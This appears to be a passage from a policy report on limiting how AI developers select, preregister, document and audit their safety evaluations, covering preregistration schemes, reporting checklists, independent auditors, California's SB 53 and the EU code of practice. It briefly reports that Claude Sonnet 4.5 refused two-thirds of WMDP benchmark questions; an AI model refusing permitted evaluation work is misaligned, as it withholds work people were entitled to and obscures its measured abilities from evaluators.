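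These rules limit interference with a finished number, but a minister can still cut the budget for an inconvenient survey or appoint a friendlier statistician. Critics of Erika McEntarfer's dismissal in the United States feared such an appointment. It is also hard to show that the rules have made the figures more accurate, because nobody knows what ministers would have done with more access.

An AI company could not copy the rules completely, because its executives need safety results to decide whether to release a model, whereas a minister doesn't need to see the unemployment rate before statisticians publish it. The company could still let its testing team decide what goes into the system card and keep a record of every change that executives request. That record would give an investigator the kind of early draft that revealed the change to China's rank at the World Bank.

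### Committing to AI tests in advance

Someone testing an AI model can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and then present the settings that worked best as a preregistered plan. It is difficult to do this secretly with a drug trial, because a trial takes years.

Outsiders can avoid this problem by registering tests for models that do not exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models from four companies. On 25 March 2026 they registered their data, configurations, exclusion rules and a rule for which future models would count. They tested the six eligible models that the companies released afterwards. A developer cannot prove good faith as easily, because it has early versions of its own model long before the public does. It would have to register its plan before those versions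 existed, or let an outside body run the tests.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers also disclose how many prompts and models they tried before settling on a plan. It accepts fifteen trial prompts if readers know about them. Researchers must also decide beforehand how to count refusals. This would have mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused two-thirds of the WMDP questions and got no credit for them.

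*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a full procedure for AI evaluations. The evaluator first states the purpose and names the system under test, then chooses the tests and the method of analysis. Before collecting the full data, the evaluator files the plan in a repository that records the date. The final report must explain any departure from the plan.

Preregistration covers all five of the choices behind a safety result, because a reader with the plan can see which promised scores are missing. But the developer still makes the choices and could register a test that almost any model would pass. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that preregistration offers "no guarantees of greater construct validity". The developer can also keep the plan private, and then only the people it shares the plan with can check the report against it.

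Few AI testers seem to preregister. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has said it does, and CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance. CAISI's draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, published by NIST, is voluntary. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), the conferences and journals that publish AI research do not require preregistration either.

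### Describing the tests more fully

Other proposals let developers choose their tests freely but ask them to describe those tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. The report should name the exact model version, the active safeguards and the number of runs. It should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. This addresses Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint that companies never say what score would change their conclusion.

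Two of the questions bear directly on pressure from leaders. One is how long the testers had to interpret the results before the model's release. A developer that allowed two days would have to disclose that. The other is whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. Answering it would put internal objections on the record but would not protect the people who raised them.

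STREAM does not assess whether the tests are any good. Its checklist has no item about tests that the developer ran but did not report, so a company could run twelve tests, report only the four with the best results, and still satisfy every item.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically collects published results and shows which details are missing, to avoid asking developers to fill in another form. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the sources left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with anyone else's.

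When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps. Outsiders may also be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the published score, so the rate of disagreement could be lower if the many unrepeated results were tested again.

The system can flag a missing detail, but it cannot find a score that a developer never published. According to a funding pitch on Manifund, the system found preregistration information for 0.0% of the 635 benchmarks. The pitch is for a competing way to record test plans, so its writer has an interest in a low number. The figure also shows only that the system found no registered plans in its sources, and some testers may keep theirs private.

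The method in the pitch would let a developer prove that it had a plan before the test without revealing the plan at that point. A computer can turn any document into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a word. The developer publishes the hash before the test and the plan afterwards, and anyone can check that the two match. But a developer could publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that made its model look best. A registry would need to count the hashed plans and require the developer to publish all of them.

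### Letting auditors choose, and deciding who pays them

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would take more of the choices away from the developer by having auditors define metrics and criteria instead of checking the ones the company has picked. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would see unpublished material, including records of how the company makes safety decisions, and could interview staff.

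The public might still learn much less than the auditors. Under the proposal, the board and executives would receive the full report, regulators would sometimes receive it, and everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. The company could also correct factual errors before publication, which is fair but gives it a chance to argue over wording. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and acknowledge that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

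An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that such changes can make a large difference. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the reported readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, much like the ambulance times just under eight minutes. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) randomly selected about half of the factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some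 of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It would also be harder to copy in AI, because few organisations can test the most advanced models and a model's honesty is harder to re-measure than smoke from a chimney. But a regulator could collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself.

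### What laws and promises require of developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It mainly covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵. Smaller models can also be unsafe, but most of the duties in these laws do not apply to them.

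SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law does not name any tests, so the developer still chooses the metric. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and give a reason, which should make metric substitution easier to spot when the metric is part of the framework.

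The state receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but has no routine access to all of the developers' test results. Developers can redact trade secrets and dangerous details from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether this ban would cover a summary that gives only true figures but omits the worst results.

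Developers may not retaliate against employees who assess these risks if those employees tell the authorities or a superior about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. A tester who objected to dropping a social bias benchmark with embarrassing results would probably not be protected.

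The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more specific about what developers must test. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code a few months after it stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework, so it must now consider at least part of what it had dropped. Carro and colleagues note that signatories must also use state-of-the-art methods and draw on independent information when they design their evaluations. Signatories still choose the tests and metrics, but in many cases they must also bring in outside evaluators.

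Signatories send a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the EU's regulator. The report includes random samples of the model's answers in each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only the reassuring ones. The public may get only a summary. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

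The table compares how far the written schemes limit each of the five choices:

| | Property | Test | Settings | Model version | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREP-Eval | Developer commits in advance | Developer commits in advance | Developer commits in advance | Developer commits in advance | Omissions visible to anyone with the plan |
| STREAM | Must be explained | Must be described | Must be described | Must be named | Developer chooses |
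| Evaluation Cards | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Missing details flagged | Recorded | Developer chooses |
| Frontier AI auditing | Four areas of risk | Auditor can choose | Auditor can choose | Auditor can choose | Standard audit report |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Each new frontier model | Summary for the public |
| EU code | Four named risks and any others identified | Developer chooses, within a general standard | Developer chooses, within a general standard | Each model covered by the code | Full report for the regulator |

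Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a further agreement, the White House accord, on 29 September 2026. According to press reports, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it has no legal force, so an employee who objects to a decision cannot rely on it in court. An auditor could restrict all five choices if it had the powers that Brundage and colleagues propose, but would restrict none if it were hired only to confirm that the company followed its own procedures.

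Anthropic has decided to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and this access may reveal more than any of these documents. Sam Altman has pledged that OpenAI will match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could see unpublished scores and notice when a test disappears from a draft. However, Anthropic still chooses the metrics for its own system cards and could end the arrangement, which is voluntary. Staff may find it easier to confide in an embedded evaluator than in a regulator, but the evaluator cannot protect their jobs.

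### Cost, secrecy and tests that have to change

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure takes more work than writing a report at the end, and that it may be counterproductive when time is very short. But pressure to drop or soften a test is probably strongest just before a launch. A developer could reduce this work by registering its standard set of tests once and recording only the changes for each new model. Even a dated list of tests, settings and pass marks would prevent much of the selection described earlier, and a company that tests models regularly should already have one.

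When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer share those details with an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. Readers would then know that somebody outside the company had seen the withheld details, but they would also need to know that the body was free to write a critical statement.

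Tests of AI models also have to change more often than drug trials, because models reach near-maximum scores on benchmarks and attackers find new methods. Preregistration permits changes as long as the developer explains them, and the date of a change can be more informative than the explanation. If a developer records, before scoring a new model, that it is retiring a saturated test, readers can rule out the new model's score as the reason. Specialists who try to make a model misbehave cannot list their attacks in advance, but they can register how many people will take part, how long they will work, and what will count as a success.

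### When compliance becomes the target

Any score for good reporting can become a target. Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation their system covers. If customers or regulators rewarded a higher percentage, companies could fill in the easy fields first, or fill all of them with vague text. The percentage would rise, but readers would learn little about whether the tests were sound.

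The five medical journals in Goldacre's study had a similar problem. All could claim to support the reporting guideline, but that was almost no evidence that the trials they published followed it. The team checked whether the trials did by comparing their plans with the papers.

An AI regulator could do the same for a few tests in each system card, chosen at random after publication, and rerun them where it had access to the model. Suppose a card reports 40 tests, five of which do not match the developer's plan or records. A regulator that checked six at random would have a 58% chance of finding at least one of the five, and checking twelve would raise the chance to 85%. To also catch tests that the developer left out of the card, the regulator would have to draw its sample from the registered plan.
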